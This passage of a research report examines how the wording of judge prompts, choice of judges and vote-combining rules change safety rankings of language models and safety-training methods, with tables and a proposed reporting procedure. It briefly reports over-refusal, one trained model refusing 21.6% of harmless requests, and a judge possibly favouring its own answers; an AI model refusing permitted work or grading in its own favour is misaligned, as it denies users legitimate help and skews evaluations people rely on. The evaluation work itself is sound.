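The individual results suggest why. Claude and Llama both favor apologies, so they can outvote Command R Plus. The jury theorem's gains depend on judges not sharing errors in this way. Claude's and Llama's position biases largely cancel, but when they disagree, Command R Plus casts the deciding vote, and it favors the first answer.

Based on the table's figures, averaging the three judges' win rates would leave an order effect of about 5 points and an apology effect of nearly 4. The actual effects under a majority vote could differ. The panel would probably do somewhat worse on new data, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the judges and to evaluate the panel.

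### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

Zhang measured how rewording affects pointwise rankings. Six models each answered HarmBench's 400 requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every answer at temperature zero under the 12 wordings described earlier, which produced about 28,800 verdicts. Zhang left out the 4.6% of verdicts that a program couldn't read.

DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. The difference was 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13.8 for Kimi K2.5, but only 4.2 for MiniMax M2 and 2.1 for GPT-4.1. Most of the variation came from small changes in phrasing. Even among wordings that gave the judge the same role and procedure, DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20.1 points.

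The rankings were much more stable than the rates. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings from two wordings was 0.89, so two rankings typically disagreed on about one of the 15 pairs of models. DeepSeek always ranked least safe, and MiniMax always ranked safest or tied for safest. Harsh wordings raised most models' rates together, so much of the change cancelled out when the models were compared, just as a judge's severity cancels out when the same judge grades every method.

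Zhang also resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times. In 83.6% of the resamples, at least two of the 12 wordings gave different safety rankings for Sonnet and GLM-5. A resample counts even if only one wording differs from the other 11, so 83.6% is not the probability that the ranking is wrong.

Most of the variation came from copyright requests, such as requests for the text of a protected book. They make up a quarter of the prompts, and the share of their answers judged harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between wordings, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Weighted by number of prompts, copyright contributes about 9.9 points of the movement and the other six categories at most 2.7 combined. An evaluator who cares mainly about weapons or fraud could get much steadier rates by reporting copyright separately.

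In a second experiment, Zhang gave different wordings to different judges, and the average tau fell to 0.74. Sonnet was more severe than GLM-5 and MiniMax M2 when given the same wordings, but in this experiment it labelled only 7.9% of answers harmful, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax and 14.2% for GLM-5, which had received the four harshest wordings. In the first experiment, Sonnet labelled an average of 17.0% of answers harmful under those four wordings, and 11.6% under the four that MiniMax later used.

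### Combining the 12 wordings into one ranking

An evaluator with 12 rates for each model still has to publish one ranking. Zhang doesn't combine the rates across wordings, so the figures below are this report's own calculations from the study's published rates.

| Model | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 1.6% | 0.50% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.5% | 4.60% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
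| Kimi K2.5 | 10.5% | 10.25% | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.1% | 14.95% | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 16.0% | 14.40% | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 26.2% | 26.00% | 13.3% | 37.5% |

The mean, the lowest rate and the highest rate all rank Sonnet as safer than GLM-5. A majority of the wordings also favors Sonnet, which has the lower rate under nine, compared with two for GLM-5 and one tie. The median instead ranks GLM-5 as safer, by 0.55 points. The other four models keep their positions under every rule.

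The median of each model's 12 rates depends only on the middle two. These are 13.8% and 15.0% for GLM-5, and 13.1% and 16.8% for Sonnet. GLM-5's three highest rates raise its mean but don't affect its median.

The evidence for either order is weak. The gap in means is only 1.9 points. With 400 prompts, the standard error of the gap between two rates near 15% is about 2.5 points if the models' results are independent, and probably somewhat less here because both models answered the same prompts. There are also more unreadable verdicts than answers that separate the two models.

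Sonnet's lead also comes almost entirely from one type of instruction. Under the six wordings that tell the judge to check each claim separately, Sonnet's average rate is about 3.8 percentage points lower than GLM-5's. Under the six that ask for one overall assessment, the averages are 17.1% and 17.2%. The mean over all 12 therefore depends on how many wordings of each type the evaluator happened to write. Sonnet was also the judge, so a preference for its own answers could have helped it.

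The exercise compares six companies' released models, not six training methods applied to one model. It shows how a rule can change a ranking, but not how often that happens with training methods. If the methods' rates are closer together than these models' rates, more pairs could change places.

### A safety patch under three judges

Han and Takahashi tested a way of modifying models under several judges and several rules for combining them. Their Safety Direction Adapter repairs models that lost some of their safety when someone fine-tuned them for another task. The main version works in three steps:

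1. Run the original safety-trained model on harmful and harmless prompts, and subtract its average internal activity on the harmless ones from its average on the harmful ones. In each layer, this gives a direction, v, which they scale to length 1.
2. For selected weight matrices W, calculate the change λv(vᵀW). Adding it strengthens the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, by 20% if λ is 0.2.
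3. Add the same change to any model that someone has fine-tuned from that original.

They applied this patch to 20 models in four groups. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful requests that a model complies with, averaged over five test sets. The judges were Qwen3.5-27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how many points the patch added to the score, depending on whose labels are used.

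| Source of labels | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three judges | 8.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen judge alone | 12.1 | -3.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Llama judge alone | -0.1 | 2.0 | -3.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma judge alone | -0.1 | -22.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Unanimous answers only | 14.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | -0.7 |
| Safe if any judge says so | 26.6 | 23.4 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

The patch improves safety in all four groups when the three judges' verdicts are combined by majority vote. But each judge, used alone, shows a loss in at least one group, and only the Qwen 27B group improves under all three.

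The Qwen judge's one loss is in the Qwen 1.7B group, and it gains only 0.3 and 1.2 points on the larger models. Gemma loses 22 points on Qwen 1.7B, while the losses of 0.1 on Llama 1B are effectively zero.

The majority vote shows a gain of 8.5 points on Llama 1B, although two of its three judges show none. This can happen because the majority depends on which answers each judge labels differently. If the Qwen judge switches to "safe" on answers that one other judge already labels safe, the majority label switches too, even if the other judges' totals stay the same. The single-judge and unanimous rows also leave out two models from the Llama 1B group and one from the Qwen 1.7B group, so the rows cover slightly different sets of models.

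Applying a discard rule across judges means keeping only unanimous answers, which removes most of the data. All three judges gave the same label to 22.4% of the patched models' answers across all 15 test sets, while three fair coins would match 25% of the time. This rule makes the safety gain larger for Llama 1B and slightly negative for Qwen 27B. On a broader score that includes misuse in cybersecurity, over-refusal and general knowledge, the two Llama groups gain 2.3 and 0.6 points under majority voting but lose 1.2 and 1.3 points on unanimous answers.

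Han and Takahashi compared five rules before choosing majority voting. Two of the five searched for refusal phrases first, and one used only such phrases. All four groups showed a safety gain under every rule, but the gain for Llama 1B ranged from 1.2 to 26.6 points depending on the rule. Han and Takahashi rejected the rule that made the gains look largest, but they had already seen the gains when they chose. Fixing the rule beforehand would have removed any doubt about the choice.

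The paper also ranks the patch against two rival repairs, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the Llama 1B group. By majority vote, the patch adds 8.5 points of safety, compared with 5.9 for RESTA and 5.8 for SafetyLock. The patch's 2.6-point lead over RESTA is smaller than the differences between judges in the table. Changing the judge might shift all three scores together and keep the ranking the same, but readers can't check because the paper gives the rivals' scores only under majority voting.

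### Alignment methods scored by win-tie rate

A cleaner comparison of training methods comes from Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They started from one fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama model and trained a copy with each of four methods:

- PPO, the reinforcement learning step in standard RLHF, trains the model to score well with a separate reward model.
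- DPO learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers.
- KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer.
- ORPO combines learning from pairs with imitating the better answer.

They also tested best-of-16, which leaves the starting model unchanged and picks the best of 16 answers with PPO's reward model.

A Llama 3.1 70B judge decided whether each answer was better than, worse than or equal to a reference answer. The score was the win-tie rate. The table gives the harmlessness results on 1,000 harmful prompts from the DataAdvisor dataset, at a temperature of 0.1. The last column is a new calculation.

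| Method | Win-tie rate | Possible half-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.6% | 49.8–99.6% |
| DPO | 97.5% | 48.8–97.5% |
| KTO | 62.9% | 31.5–62.9% |
| ORPO | 50.0% | 25.0–50.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 11.8% | 5.9–11.8% |
| Starting model | 8.5% | 4.3–8.5% |

The paper doesn't report ties separately, so readers can calculate only a range for the half-tie rate, which is the average of the strict and win-tie rates. The range runs from half the win-tie rate, if every success was a tie, to the full win-tie rate, if every success was an outright win.

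Half-tie scoring could not move best-of-16 or the starting model above any of the four training methods, because even ORPO's lowest possible rate, 25.0%, is higher than 11.8%. But it could reorder the four. DPO would pass PPO if its share of outright wins exceeded PPO's by more than 2.1 points, the gap between their win-tie rates. This is possible, because DPO matched or beat the reference's constructive guidance on 55.7% of prompts, compared with 22.1% for PPO. However, the judge rated harmlessness separately, and its instructions included examples in which a bare refusal and a more helpful one tied on safety, so DPO's better guidance may not have earned it more outright wins.

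Those examples suggest that many of the successes were ties, which makes the results of strict scoring even harder to predict. The strict rate could be anywhere from zero to the win-tie rate, so the published figures don't guarantee any part of the order.

Janiak and colleagues say that the win-tie rate reduces position bias, but their published prompt always shows the reference answer first. A bias toward either position would therefore affect every score, though it might affect all the methods similarly and leave their ranking unchanged. The researchers also checked 1,920 of the judge's verdicts across several criteria and found that people agreed with 98.4% of those on safety. Agreement can be that high when most verdicts are ties, so it is weak evidence that the judge is right in the cases that would separate PPO from DPO.

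### A lead that survived six judges

Some conclusions stay the same when the judge changes. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. Before each reply, the model assesses the user's intent in writing and commits to a decision, such as "comply" or "refuse". One version of the training rewards the model when its final decision matches the conversation's known type, harmful or harmless. The other uses a separate harmfulness classifier to grade the final reply.

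They compared both versions with six other training methods, using the same training data and two starting models. GPT-5 mini judged the replies. The table gives the average percentage of safe replies on five sets of attacks.

| Starting model | Reward from known type | Reward from classifier | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 93.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |

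Ma and colleagues report that their method kept its lead under five more judges, even though the six judges' individual verdicts were only moderately correlated. The better version led the best rival by 6.6 points on Llama and 7.7 on Qwen, so reversing the order would have taken many disagreements in the rival's favor. However, this lead is only in safety. On Llama, the version with the classifier refused 21.6% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test, compared with 10.0% for the starting model. A ranking that gave enough weight to over-refusal could put a different method first.

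Manoranjan and colleagues also found that two other judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5, agreed with their main judge about SHARD. Neither check varied the rule for flips, so they are evidence that the conclusions hold with a different judge, but not that they hold with a different scoring rule.

### How little direct evidence exists

There is very little direct evidence on how flip rules affect rankings of safety training methods. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant varied the answers, Zhang varied the instructions, and Han and Takahashi varied the judges and the way they combined them. None of them scored one set of two-order verdicts on several safety training methods under the tie, averaging and discard rules. The closest case is probably Huang and Galatolo's comparison of two versions of DPO, described earlier, because their counts let readers do part of the calculation and the order reverses, but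 one comparison can't show how common such reversals are.

Anyone who has kept the verdicts from both answer orders could run a direct test without new judge calls. The test should use copies of one model, so that differences in flip rates come from the training methods. It could show whether the rules disagree, but human labels on a sample of the flipped pairs would be needed to show which rule came closest to the correct ranking.

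### A procedure for reporting

Until such evidence exists, evaluators can check whether their own rankings depend on the rule:

1. **Fix the rules before collecting verdicts.** Choose one main rule and a short list of alternatives, along with the judges and the wordings. The half-tie rate is a reasonable main rule for comparisons with a baseline, and the mean is a reasonable one for repeated pointwise verdicts.
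2. **Publish the counts for each method.** For pairwise verdicts, these are wins, losses, flips and ties that the judge called in both orders. For pointwise verdicts, they are the harmful, safe and unreadable verdicts under each wording, preferably for each answer.
3. **Recompute the ranking under the alternative rules.** If one method's lower bound, with every flip counted against it, is above another's upper bound, no way of assigning the flips can reverse their order on those prompts.
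4. **Call close methods unranked if their order changes.** The other methods can keep their places.

For Zhang's six models, this puts MiniMax M2, GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 in the first three places, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 sharing the next two and DeepSeek V3 last. It would leave Huang and Galatolo's two methods unranked, which fits the nearly even result when their judge compared the two directly. It would also leave the invented methods A and B from the earlier example unranked.

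One objection is that almost any close ranking will change under some rule, so a determined critic could make every result look uncertain. Fixing the list of alternative rules in advance limits this. Each alternative should also answer the evaluator's question. If the question is only whether training made a model less safe, the win-tie rate is relevant and a low strict rate is not a reason to withhold the result.

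The procedure can't detect a bias that persists when the answer order changes, such as a preference for apologies. To look for one, an evaluator can repeat Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's second test by adding the same apology to all of one method's answers and measuring how much its win rate changes. If the change is larger than the method's lead, and the methods differ in how often they apologize, the lead may come from the apologies. People should then label a sample of each method's answers, because the audit of 6,642 human labels found that judges can be wrong about most of the answers they flag.
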